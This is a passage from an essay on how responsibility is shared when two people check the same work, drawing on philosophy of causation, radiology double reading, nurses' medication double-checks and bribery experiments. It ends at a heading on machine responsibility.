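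Hardy Victim is a case of joint causation. A's shot alone was not enough, and the two bullets together made up a single cause. A supplied only part of that cause, so Kaiserman concludes that A is only partly responsible. The more B's bullet contributed, the smaller A's part was.

Kaiserman's answer is that A's share is smaller because A did less of the causing, whether or not anyone is responsible for the rest, so responsibility isn't being divided like a pie. Suppose that nobody fired the second bullet, and that a gun on a shelf went off by accident at just the right moment. A's contribution would be the same as before, and so would A's share, although nobody would bear the rest. The same would presumably be true if a machine took the gun's place.

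Zimmerman denies that A is any less responsible in Hardy Victim. He argues that every shooting depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest and nothing standing in the way, and that B's bullet is one more such condition. Kaiserman replies that when people judge responsibility, they usually treat normal conditions as background, whether "normal" means statistically typical, working as designed or permitted by some rule. A clear line of fire is part of this background, but a second assassin is not.

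Kaiserman's reply is reasonable for assassins but harder to apply to radiologists. The programme is not meant to produce misses, which suggests treating a colleague's miss as a cause. But Dutch researchers estimated that a single radiologist misses over a third of cancers, so a miss is not unusual, and it may be expected when the tumour is very faint. If the colleague's miss counts as background rather than a cause, the other radiologist's miss was enough for the all-clear, and that radiologist's share rises from partial to full. Kaiserman accepts that the choice of background depends on context.

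He also separates responsibility for an outcome from blame. The assassins in Hardy Victim did not know that one bullet would not be enough, and he allows that each may be just as much to blame as a lone assassin. This makes his claim about partial responsibility easier to accept, but less important to anyone who mainly wants to know whom to blame.

### Full responsibility for everyone

Kirk Ludwig disagrees with Kaiserman about joint causation. In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019), he imagines ten men who beat someone to death. Their blows are equally powerful, and the victim dies only because all ten take part. If responsibility followed causal contribution, each man would be responsible for a tenth of the death, even though each intended the victim to die. Ludwig holds that each man is as responsible as if he had killed the victim alone.

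Ludwig bases this on what the men intend. Each gang member aims at the victim's death, as a lone killer does, and his plan relies on the other nine men's blows just as a lone killer's plan relies on the gun working. This is close to Zimmerman's point about cooperation from the world, except that Ludwig's killers know about the cooperation and count on it. Ludwig extends the argument to a beating in which any nine men's blows would have been enough. He suggests that the tenth man is no more excused than a gunman who always shoots his victims with two guns at once.

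Radiologists do not intend to miss cancers, so this explanation does not apply to them directly. But Ludwig also discusses harm that people foresee without intending it. In his example, an aquarium pays a dollar for each bucket of water that anyone pours into a tank. Ten men working separately notice that a toddler has fallen in, but keep pouring until the child drowns. Ludwig holds each of them as responsible as someone who had filled the tank alone, because the duty not to harm people covers more than intended harm. He applies the same standard to harm that people *should* have foreseen. By that standard, a radiologist who carelessly passed the image would be as responsible for the missed cancer as a sole reader who did the same, whichever rule the programme used. A radiologist who looked carefully would have the same good excuse with or without a colleague.

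Ludwig makes an exception for harms that are only the sum of separate smaller ones. If an armoured car overturns and twenty bystanders each take $1,000, each is responsible for $1,000, not the full $20,000. Similarly, if a hospital gives two radiologists half the images each to read alone, each is responsible only for the cancers missed in their own half. The exception doesn't apply if both read every image, because a cancer they both miss is a single harm, not the sum of two smaller ones.

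Ludwig and Kaiserman are partly answering different questions. Ludwig mainly asks how much blame each person deserves, and it is hard to believe that killers can reduce their guilt by recruiting accomplices. Kaiserman can agree with this and still say that each killer did only part of the killing.

### How close each person came to making the difference

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern take a different approach and propose a formula. They start with the test lawyers use most often, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern gives the example of a forest in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either is enough to start a fire, the forest would have burned without the match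 and also without the lightning, so neither counts as a cause under this test.

The solution is to ask whether the outcome *would* depend on the act if something else were different. The fire would have depended on the match if lightning had not struck, so the match is a cause. Chockler and Halpern then measure how much else has to be different:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of changes that would make the act pivotal. An act that was already pivotal needs no changes, so it scores 1, and an act that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

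Their main illustration is a committee of eleven that decides by simple majority. If a motion passes 6–5, every supporter is pivotal, because one switch would defeat it. If it passes 11–0, a supporter becomes pivotal only after five of the others switch sides, making the vote 6–5. N is therefore 5, and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

| Vote | Changes needed (N) | Each supporter's degree | Sum over all supporters |
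|---|---|---|---|
| **6–5** | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **8–3** | 2 | 1/3 | 2⅔ |
| **11–0** | 5 | 1/6 | 1⅚ |

Anyone who voted against the motion scores 0. With a vote of 1001–0, each supporter's degree falls to 1/501.

A motion needs six votes to pass. On Kaiserman's approach, by contrast, each supporter is therefore part of a joint cause made up of six votes, whether the motion passes narrowly or unanimously, and it is not obvious that a supporter's share should change with the size of the majority.

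The formula gives an odder result when two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy scores 0 because he is not a cause. Suzy scores only 1/2, because whether the bottle broke would have depended on her throw only if Billy had not thrown. Although only she broke the bottle, she has half the responsibility she would have had without Billy's throw.

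Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the other actions open to them out of their measure. Both matter to a moral judgement, and they do not present the measure as a complete account of moral responsibility. They also define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as any of them knew, that was his chance of being the one who killed the prisoner.

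The measure also has some appeal as psychology. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argue in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* that ordinary judgements of responsibility depend partly on how close someone came to being pivotal.

### One missed cancer under two rules

When both radiologists miss under the either-reader rule, each miss is necessary for the all-clear, but neither is enough on its own. N, the number of changes needed to make a miss pivotal, is therefore 0, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each radiologist a degree of responsibility of 1. On Kaiserman's account, this is joint causation, as in Hardy Victim, and each radiologist is partly responsible.

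Under the both-readers rule, each radiologist's miss was sufficient for the outcome, but neither was necessary. A miss would have been pivotal only if the other radiologist had flagged the image. Because that is one change, the formula gives each radiologist 1/2. On Kaiserman's account, this is overdetermination, as in Two Assassins, and each radiologist is fully responsible.

| | Either-reader rule | Both-readers rule |
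|---|---|---|
| **Each miss was** | Necessary but not sufficient | Sufficient but not necessary |
| **Chockler and Halpern** | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| **Kaiserman** | Partly responsible | Fully responsible |
| **Ludwig, if both were careless** | Fully responsible | Fully responsible |

The rankings reverse because Chockler and Halpern measure how close an act came to being necessary for the outcome, while Kaiserman measures how close it came to being sufficient. When a programme uses only one radiologist, a miss is both necessary and sufficient, so the accounts agree. With two readers, each miss is either necessary or sufficient, but not both, depending on the rule for combining their verdicts.

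Chockler and Halpern's ranking fits a question the woman might well ask, whether this radiologist could have prevented what happened to her. The radiologist could have prevented it alone under the either-reader rule, but not under the both-readers rule. Each radiologist therefore had more control over the final result under the either-reader rule, and control matters to blame.

Kaiserman's ranking fits a different intuition, that it is strange for one radiologist's failure to reduce the other's responsibility. Under the both-readers rule, each radiologist's miss was enough to settle the matter by itself. If the colleague had flagged the tumour, the remaining miss would have been pivotal and the formula would have scored it 1. Because the colleague missed it too, the formula gives exactly the same reading a score of 1/2.

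Kaiserman charges on this basis that the measure commits the pie fallacy. He points to Chockler and Halpern's remark that responsibility is more diffuse when a motion passes 9–0 than when it passes 5–4. But responsibility also seems more diffuse in a vote of 100–99 than in a vote of 1–0, although the formula gives every supporter a value of 1 in both. Kaiserman suspects that responsibility seems diffuse just because of the number of people who share it, and that this impression is itself the fallacy.

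Taken literally, the charge fails. The formula does not divide a fixed amount, since the supporters' degrees add up to 6 in a 6–5 vote and to less than 2 in an 11–0 vote. Nor does it reduce anyone's degree because another *person* is responsible. The arsonist's degree falls to 1/2 because of lightning, which isn't morally responsible for anything. Kaiserman defends his own partial shares with the same kind of example. But his suspicion about the motive is fair, and a milder criticism still holds, which is that the formula gives people a lower degree of responsibility when somebody else would have caused the same harm. If it were used to measure blame, two assassins who both acted to make sure of a death would each get less blame than a lone assassin.

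Kaiserman's account has a matching weakness under the either-reader rule. A radiologist who reads alone and misses a tumour is fully responsible. If the hospital then hires a second reader, who also misses the tumour, the first is only partly responsible for the same mistake. Kaiserman can correctly reply that the first reader's miss was less powerful because it no longer guaranteed the all-clear. But the woman may wonder why a safeguard that failed should reduce anyone's responsibility.

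Both rankings depend on facts that neither radiologist knew while reading. Someone about to read an image can more usefully ask how much a miss would matter, given that the colleague's verdict is still unknown. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010), Peter Vallentyne proposes roughly that people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they knowingly made it more likely through their choice. On this view, someone who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a tyre that was about to fail.

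His account concerns choices, and a miss is hardly a choice, but the idea is easy to adapt by comparing a miss with a flag. Suppose the image shows a tumour and the colleague has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it, about the Dutch average. Under the either-reader rule, a miss raises the chance of a wrong all-clear from zero to 36 per cent. Under the both-readers rule, that chance is 36 per cent even if the first reader flags the tumour, because the colleague may miss it. A miss by the first reader raises it to 100 per cent, an increase of 64 percentage points.

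Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame supports the same conclusion. Under the either-reader rule, a radiologist who misses the tumour has a 36 per cent chance of bearing responsibility of degree 1. Otherwise the colleague catches it and there is no wrong all-clear, so the expected degree of responsibility is 0.36. Under the both-readers rule, the miss has a 64 per cent chance of being pivotal, so the expected degree is at least 0.64. Judged in advance, a miss is therefore worse under the both-readers rule, even though the degree of responsibility is lower by their formula once both have missed.

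But this depends on how visible the tumour is. If the colleague has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing it, a miss raises the risk by 70 points under the either-reader rule and by 30 under the both-readers rule. So neither rule always gives a radiologist's miss more weight. These figures also don't measure carelessness, which is the same under both rules if the radiologist looks at the image in the same way.

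### One person after another

Banks usually apply the four-eyes principle in sequence. Suppose a clerk types the wrong amount into a payment and a manager approves it without looking. The wrong payment went through only because both people made mistakes, as with a wrong all-clear under the either-reader rule. But the sequence adds a new temptation to say that responsibility passed to the manager on approval.

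Kaiserman tests this thought with a case. A plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse, which goes out. B, another enemy of the victim, happens to walk past and relights it. A seems less responsible for the death than if the bomb had gone off as planned. This is better explained by A's act turning out not to be enough than by B taking over responsibility, because A's responsibility seems to fall just as much if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning cannot take over responsibility from anyone. Similarly, the clerk's typing error was not enough to send the money. That may reduce the clerk's share, but it would do so even if a computer fault had released the payment.

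The manager cannot pass responsibility back to the clerk either. Kaiserman imagines that B saves ten people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto another track, where it kills one person. B is equally responsible for that death whether the trolley got loose by accident or A released it, knowing what B would do, in order to have that person killed. B may even deserve praise for the decision, but only because it saved ten people, not because A is guilty. Likewise, a manager who approves payments without reading them is no less responsible if the clerk turns out to be a thief. A manager who checked properly and was deceived by a skilful forgery does have an excuse, based on what the manager could have known.

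Kaiserman applies the same reasoning to organisations. In one example, a man kills somebody to further the aims of a terrorist group, without instructions from it. If the group had expelled him the day before and he had not yet heard, it might not be responsible for the killing, but it is hard to see why his own responsibility would be greater. Similarly, a hospital's responsibility for a bad rota does not in itself reduce a radiologist's share, though the exhaustion caused by the rota may.

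### Why compensation has to add up

Compensation is different because the payments are meant to add up to the loss. If the missed cancer costs the woman £60,000 in lost earnings and care, and two people each pay her £60,000, she receives twice what she lost. Blame has no such limit because it isn't meant to match a particular amount, so both people can apologise to her in full without one apology being too many. People who think of responsibility as a pie to be divided may be applying a rule that makes sense for damages.

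In most cases, however, the law holds a defendant liable for the whole loss or for none of it, as Kaiserman (2017) notes in *Partial Liability*. He argues that defendants should instead pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. This could leave a victim without full compensation. If a radiologist's carelessness and an unforeseeable equipment fault each contributed half of the £60,000 loss, the radiologist would owe £30,000 and perhaps nobody would owe the rest. Under the both-readers rule, by contrast, two careless radiologists might each be liable for the full £60,000, and another rule would have to stop the woman from collecting it twice.

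Lawyers and economists have borrowed the *Shapley value* from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to divide a total among the people who produced it together. To calculate each person's share, one adds the people one at a time, records how much each adds to the result, and averages that amount over every possible order. Under the either-reader rule, the second miss produces the whole harm; under the both-readers rule, the first does. Each radiologist comes first in half the possible orders, so each one's share is half the harm, or £30,000, under both rules.

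The shares always add up to the total, so the method is well suited to apportioning damages. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* uses it to divide a victim's loss among several wrongdoers, including those whose wrongs followed one another. But the method ignores the difference between necessary and sufficient misses, the point on which Kaiserman disagrees with Chockler and Halpern.

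Other researchers have used the Shapley value to divide blame as well. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) objects that this may assign more blame to people who contribute more to a task. A radiologist who takes on most of a department's reading will probably account for most of its missed cancers, even if every reading was careful. Dividing the harm by contribution would blame the radiologist for doing more of the work.

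## How a second check catches errors, and when two checkers do less than expected

An organisation that adds a second checker expects the pair to miss fewer errors than one person would. How many fewer depends on how often each checker misses an error, whether they tend to miss the same ones, and whether having a partner makes either of them less careful. This last question is partly psychological and partly moral.

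### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of errors, and one alarm is enough to stop the work, as under the either-reader rule. If their misses are independent, so that one checker missing an error doesn't affect whether the other misses it, the second checker misses a tenth of what the first missed, and the pair misses only 1 per cent. A third independent checker would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, note that engineers have long used this reasoning to justify installing spare components, and that many safety analysts recommend extra people for the same reason.

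But people's misses are rarely independent. The general formula for the chance that both checkers miss an error is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people miss exactly the same errors. The first term is the result for independent checkers, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The correlation between two events is the amount by which their joint probability exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of their standard deviations, where an event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

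If both miss rates are 10 per cent and ρ is 0.3, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 per cent, of errors, nearly four times the 1 per cent that independent checkers would miss. The second checker misses 10 per cent of all errors but 37 per cent of those the first checker missed, which are the ones the second check is there to catch.

Suppose that sharing the job makes both people less careful, and each one's miss rate rises to 20 per cent. With the same correlation, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8 per cent of errors. One careful person working alone would have missed 10 per cent, so the organisation is paying a second person to reduce the miss rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

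| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay careful (10% each)** | 1% | 3.7% |
| **One eases off (10% and 20%)** | 2% | 5.6% |
| **Both ease off (20% each)** | 4% | 8.8% |

These inputs are illustrative, and real miss rates and correlations vary by task. Whatever the inputs, a pair working under the either-reader rule never misses more errors than its better member does. Strong correlation can make a second check useless, but the check does harm only if it changes how the checkers behave. In this example, two independent checkers would do worse than one careful person only if their individual miss rates rose from 10 to almost 32 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 22 per cent.

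A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound cases, an independent pair flags 9.75 per cent of them. Correlation helps here, because two checkers who tend to wrongly flag the same cases flag fewer sound cases in total. A correlation of 0.3 would lower the figure to about 8.3 per cent. In the study of 99,013 breast screens, double reading produced between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found.

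Requiring both checkers to flag a case has the opposite effect. Two independent checkers with the same rates would wrongly flag only 0.25 per cent of sound cases, but they would miss 19 per cent of errors, almost twice as many as either would alone. An organisation that wants a second person to catch mistakes must therefore let a single objection be enough.

### Why two people miss the same errors

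Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet, because some errors are harder to see than others, as a faint tumour is for two radiologists reading the same scan. Suppose nine errors in ten are easy, and each checker misses 5 per cent of the easy errors and 55 per cent of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 10 per cent of all errors. If their misses were uncorrelated, the pair would miss 1 per cent. Instead, the pair misses 3.25 per cent, and nearly all of those errors are hard ones. This is a correlation of 0.25, and it comes entirely from the material they are checking.

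Shared training or a smudged label can also lead two people to make the same mistake. Keeping the checkers apart does not solve these problems. Pairing people with different strengths might help more, as might having the second person work from different evidence, such as the original prescription rather than a colleague's copy.

Communication between the checkers is another source of correlation, and it is easier to control. In hospitals, two nurses perform an *independent* double-check when each verifies a medicine without telling the other what they expect to find. In a *primed* check, one gives the other information first. If a nurse asks a colleague to confirm that a syringe contains 5 milligrams, the colleague is more likely to see that amount. An independent double-check doesn't guarantee that the nurses' misses will be statistically independent, because both can still misread the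 same smudged label.

Another weakness of checking in sequence is that a better first check may make the second harder to do properly. If 1 payment in 100 contains an error and the clerk who checks first catches 90 per cent of these, only about 1 in 1,000 of the payments that reach the manager for approval will contain an error. Cymek and colleagues use the term *learned carelessness* for the way people gradually stop verifying a machine that always seems to work. A reliable clerk could plausibly have the same effect on a manager.

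### People who check less when they have a partner

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could act too. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let participants overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

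Unlike people in an emergency, people doing routine checks know in advance what they have to do. Cymek and colleagues tested routine checking in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, had to do mental arithmetic and change the coolant in two tanks while supervising an automatic system. In about 48 minutes, the system made 144 reports on the state of a reaction chamber, each with a proposed action. To verify a report, a participant had to click on two items of raw data within a few seconds.

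Some participants were solely responsible for this task. Others met a partner and sat on the other side of a screen from them. The experimenters told each pair that both partners would monitor the same system, that only the team's performance would be evaluated, and that a report would count as checked for both partners if either found an error in it.

The people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, and those with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125 reports, counting every report that at least one partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, this does not prove that pairs are no better than individuals. Two people who each checked at the solo rate and chose their reports independently would have covered about 137.

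The shortfall came from each person checking less, not from overlap between partners. Two people who each check 85 of 144 reports independently should cover about 119 between them, and the real pairs covered slightly more. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners gradually checked less. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were or how liable they felt for the task. Those with partners may not have noticed that they were making less effort.

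The automatic system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers could measure how often people looked but not which errors they would have caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments, in which participants again supervised an automatic system alone or with a partner, but the system sometimes failed. Of the participants with partners, one group understood that only the team's result would be evaluated, and the other expected individual feedback afterwards.

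In the group without individual feedback, each person found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. This suggests that pairs fail when nobody can tell the partners' work apart, and that an organisation can reduce the problem by giving each partner individual feedback.

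One explanation, which Cymek and colleagues take from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect it to help bring about something they value. Under the either-reader rule, a checker's alarm changes the outcome only if the partner misses the error, so if the partner catches 90 per cent of errors, nine out of ten correct alarms will make no difference. Individual feedback still gives the checker a reason to look carefully, because it depends on what the checker finds, whether or not the partner finds it too.

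If this explanation is right, people will put in less effort as the group grows. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the guarding of nuclear sites, calculated that if each additional person made everyone about 15 per cent less reliable, a crew of two or three would still do better than one person, but a larger one would eventually do worse. Suppose one guard would catch 90 per cent of intruders, and everyone's rate drops by 15 percentage points with each extra guard. If their misses are independent, two or three guards catch about 94 per cent between them, four catch 91 per cent and five catch only 83 per cent. The four-eyes principle usually involves only two people, who would still do better than one on these figures.

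### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence on double-checking in everyday work. A nurse about to give a high-risk medicine must often ask a second nurse to check it, because nobody else will have a chance to stop a mistake after that. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found only thirteen studies of how well this works and how often nurses do it. The reviewers rated three as good. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

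An older trial found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, or about one error avoided for every 1,160 doses. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the researchers who ran the trial doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. It could still be worth having if the avoided error were fatal.

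Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the children's medication charts. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained at length that the check had to be independent. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these, or 1 per cent. They did a primed check for 3,296 and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

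The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. There were 72 errors for every 100 doses that nurses double-checked and 71 for every 100 that they did not, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the researchers estimated that double-checking reduced the odds of an error by 11 per cent. But the uncertainty ranged from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase, so a modest benefit remains possible. The time spent is more certain. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

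Another result from the same hospital suggests that primed checks may still have some value. Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy left the choice to them. Almost all of these checks were primed too, yet there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check. A nurse who asks because of a doubt can direct a colleague to the doubtful point, whereas one who asks because the rules require it may only want a signature. However, nurses chose to check more often when they were not busy with something else, so calmer conditions may explain some of the difference in errors.

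Because nurses rarely did an independent check, the Sydney study could not show whether independent checks work. Simulations provide a little evidence. In one, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a patient in a scenario with a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs who had to double-check, 33 per cent noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9 and 54 per cent of the pairs who did not have to. The pairs that checked independently found both errors more often than those that did a primed check, but the two groups handled different medicines, one of which may have made nurses more cautious.

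In other simulations, double-checking caught nothing. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that the team had made before two nurses did their double-check, and that the nurses could still have stopped. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that had gone wrong but did not recognise the error. The formula would count these as joint misses. In the remaining cases, the check seems to have left out the step altogether, and making two checkers more independent does not help if neither looks at the step with the error.

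The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, disputes the pessimistic reading of this evidence. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it agrees that good studies are scarce, but argues that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. ISMP is right to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of failure. But with so few good studies, the case for independent checks rests largely on the arithmetic, which assumes that people will carry them out.

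In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses often don't double-check medicines. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medicine rooms, and sometimes no second nurse was available. Some nurses skipped the check deliberately when a medicine seemed low-risk or when they trusted a colleague's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also note that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and that two checkers who are unsure of their roles may each leave responsibility to the other. They conclude that most missed checks result from the way hospitals organise the work. Reminders, training and barcode systems that record checks improved compliance in some studies, but a record that two people checked does not show how carefully they looked.

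Results outside medicine are no more encouraging. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found only nine studies: two from aviation, three of tasks in chemical manufacturing, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None of them showed that two people detected errors better than one. Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate*, their guide to human checking in high-hazard work, that industry still trusts such checks.

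Breast screening is a clear exception, since second readers do find cancers that the first readers missed. In the study of 99,013 screens, the second radiologist read the whole image without knowing the first one's verdict, and each reader's verdict was recorded. This prevented priming and made each reader's work identifiable. Reading images is also the radiologist's main task, whereas a nurse who checks a colleague's syringe has to interrupt other work to do it. The difference in results between the two settings fits the laboratory evidence on loafing, though no single experiment has compared them.

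### Partners who restrain and partners who embolden

Banks and governments also use the four-eyes principle to prevent fraud and bribery. A second person seems to help even more here than in catching errors, because either person can stop a corrupt deal simply by refusing. If a briber needs two officials' consent, and each would independently agree 25 per cent of the time, both will agree only about 6 per cent of the time.

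Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In the basic game, one player could send an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official who rejected the money kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted it could either do nothing in return or do the briber a favour worth 16 points, which cost the official 4 points and the public 24. The public's losses were taken from other participants or, in some sessions, from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same players met for ten rounds.

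In some versions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If that failed too, the choice that was worse for the briber prevailed, so each official had a veto. Yet the share of possible deals that ended in a completed favour rose from 25 per cent with one official to 47 per cent with two, or 42 per cent when the two had to split the bribe.

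Schikora thinks pairs were better at working out how to make money. An official who took a bribe and gave nothing back gained 4 points in that round, but gave the briber a reason to stop paying. Two officials who discussed the matter were more likely to see that returning the favour would earn them more over ten rounds. If so, part of the low rate among single officials came from short-sightedness rather than honesty. The veto protected an official who wanted to cheat the briber as well as one who wanted to refuse the bribe. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the simple arithmetic, but weaker evidence that a partner makes honest people corrupt.

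Other bribery experiments have produced mixed results. Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering bribes or taking them, except that German women were less corrupt in groups. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle* reports that the principle significantly reduced corruption, because bribers became less certain how large a bribe the officials would accept. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters introduced a go-between who knew the lowest bribe that would work.

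Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, points out that partners could communicate in the experiments where the principle increased corruption. That could explain part of the disagreement, since people who talk can coordinate and reassure each other. But a partner can also have an effect even if the two never talk.

Behnk, Hao and Reuben showed this in *Partners in Crime* (2017), an experiment with 197 students in Spain. A "sender" chose which of two messages to give a "receiver", who then picked one of ten options without knowing what any of them paid. One message pointed the receiver to an option that paid everyone €10, and the other to an option that paid the receiver €3 and usually paid the sender more than €10. In some sessions this second message was a lie, and in others it was true but unwelcome. The researchers varied the sender's payment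 to find the smallest extra amount for which each sender would choose the second message.

When there were two senders, the harmful message went out only if both chose it, and they could not communicate. Senders demanded an extra payment that was €1.40 lower on average than when they acted alone, a large drop given that the average across both conditions was €3.28. Senders with a partner also felt less guilt after sending the harmful message and considered it more acceptable. Even the receivers thought it more acceptable when two people had sent it.

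In another version, the second person received the same money but had no say in the decision. Senders then demanded about as much as those who acted alone. The result therefore depended on somebody else taking part in the decision, not on wanting to benefit a partner.

Behnk and colleagues measured how willing each person was to do harm, not how often a two-person rule would allow harm to happen. Adding a partner can make both people more willing and still prevent more harm than it causes. If each person would agree to a fraud 50 per cent of the time alone and 60 per cent of the time with a partner, two people deciding independently would both agree only 36 per cent of the time. Each person's willingness would have to rise above about 71 per cent before adding the second person made fraud more likely. In Schikora's experiment, where the officials could also persuade each other, the rule failed.

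Evidence on dishonesty in general supports some caution about partners. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021) is a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Writing in Scientific American, the researchers report that groups took on average 35.6 per cent of the extra money they could get by lying. This does not by itself show that groups lie more than individuals. But in some of the tasks, two partners rolled dice in turn and could earn a bonus by reporting the same number, and dishonesty spread from one partner to the other and grew over the rounds. It is therefore unwise to assume that two people's honesty is independent.

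These games also differ from a bank in that the second official and the second sender both stood to profit from the harm. An approver in a bank ordinarily gains nothing from a clerk's fraud unless the clerk offers a share, and offering one to an honest colleague is dangerous. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, includes the four-eyes principle among anti-corruption measures that critics call costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. The experiments best support that criticism where partners share the gains, know each other and work together for a long time. An organisation can change all three conditions, for example by rotating staff so that nobody knows who will approve the next payment.

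### Whether a checker may ease off

A checker who eases off can plausibly argue that if a colleague catches nine errors in ten, most of the effort of a second check makes no difference, and the time might do more good elsewhere. Parfit's rescue cases support this reasoning. A hospital that spends 133 nursing hours a day on checks with no detectable benefit has good reason to consider other uses for that time.

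This defence works for a hospital that changes its policy, but not for a nurse who privately decides to look less carefully. When a hospital drops a check, everyone knows that only one person is checking. A nurse who signs without checking deceives a colleague, as the careless second reader did. An honest single check is better than a pretended double check because the first nurse knows to take extra care or ask somebody else.

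The defence also depends on the colleague not reasoning in the same way. The colleague catches nine errors in ten only by looking carefully, and has the same excuse for not doing so. In the earlier example with correlated misses, the pair's miss rate rises from 3.7 to 5.6 per cent when one checker eases off, and from 5.6 to 8.8 per cent when the other does too. A lapse therefore adds more missed errors if the partner is also careless, and a checker who cannot see the partner at work doesn't know which risk they are taking. That uncertainty is a further reason for Kempt and Nagel's duty of care.

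This duty also applies to the person who goes first. A clerk who types quickly because a manager will look over the payments is using the manager's check to catch careless mistakes, when it is meant for mistakes the clerk could not have avoided. The manager may rely on the clerk for things outside the manager's own check, but nobody can rely on a colleague for what they are supposed to check themselves. The law has its own rules on how far colleagues may trust each other's work.

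If both readers check less carefully and an error gets through, both are at fault, because under the either-reader rule each could have stopped it alone. The same is true of two officials who each have a veto and both approve a bribe. The senders in the Spanish experiment felt less guilty with a partner, but each could have protected the receiver by choosing the other message.

In the loafing experiments, people with partners checked much less but reported no less motivation, so some may have slackened without realising it. Anyone who did is less blameworthy than someone who deliberately skips a check to go home early. But someone who knows about this tendency can take simple precautions, such as recording a verdict before looking at the colleague's, and is more blameworthy if they don't.

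The employer has more control than the checkers over most of the other causes. A checker can decide how carefully to look, but usually cannot decide whom to work with, whether the colleague's answer is already on the form, or how many checks to fit into an hour. Those choices largely determine how strongly the two checkers' misses are correlated. When nearly all the nurses in a hospital do primed checks despite a clear policy, individual failings of character are unlikely to be the reason. A manager who knows the checks are primed, but counts the signatures and reports that every dose was independently checked, is at fault even if no child has yet received the wrong medicine.

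## Whether a machine can carry a share of the responsibility

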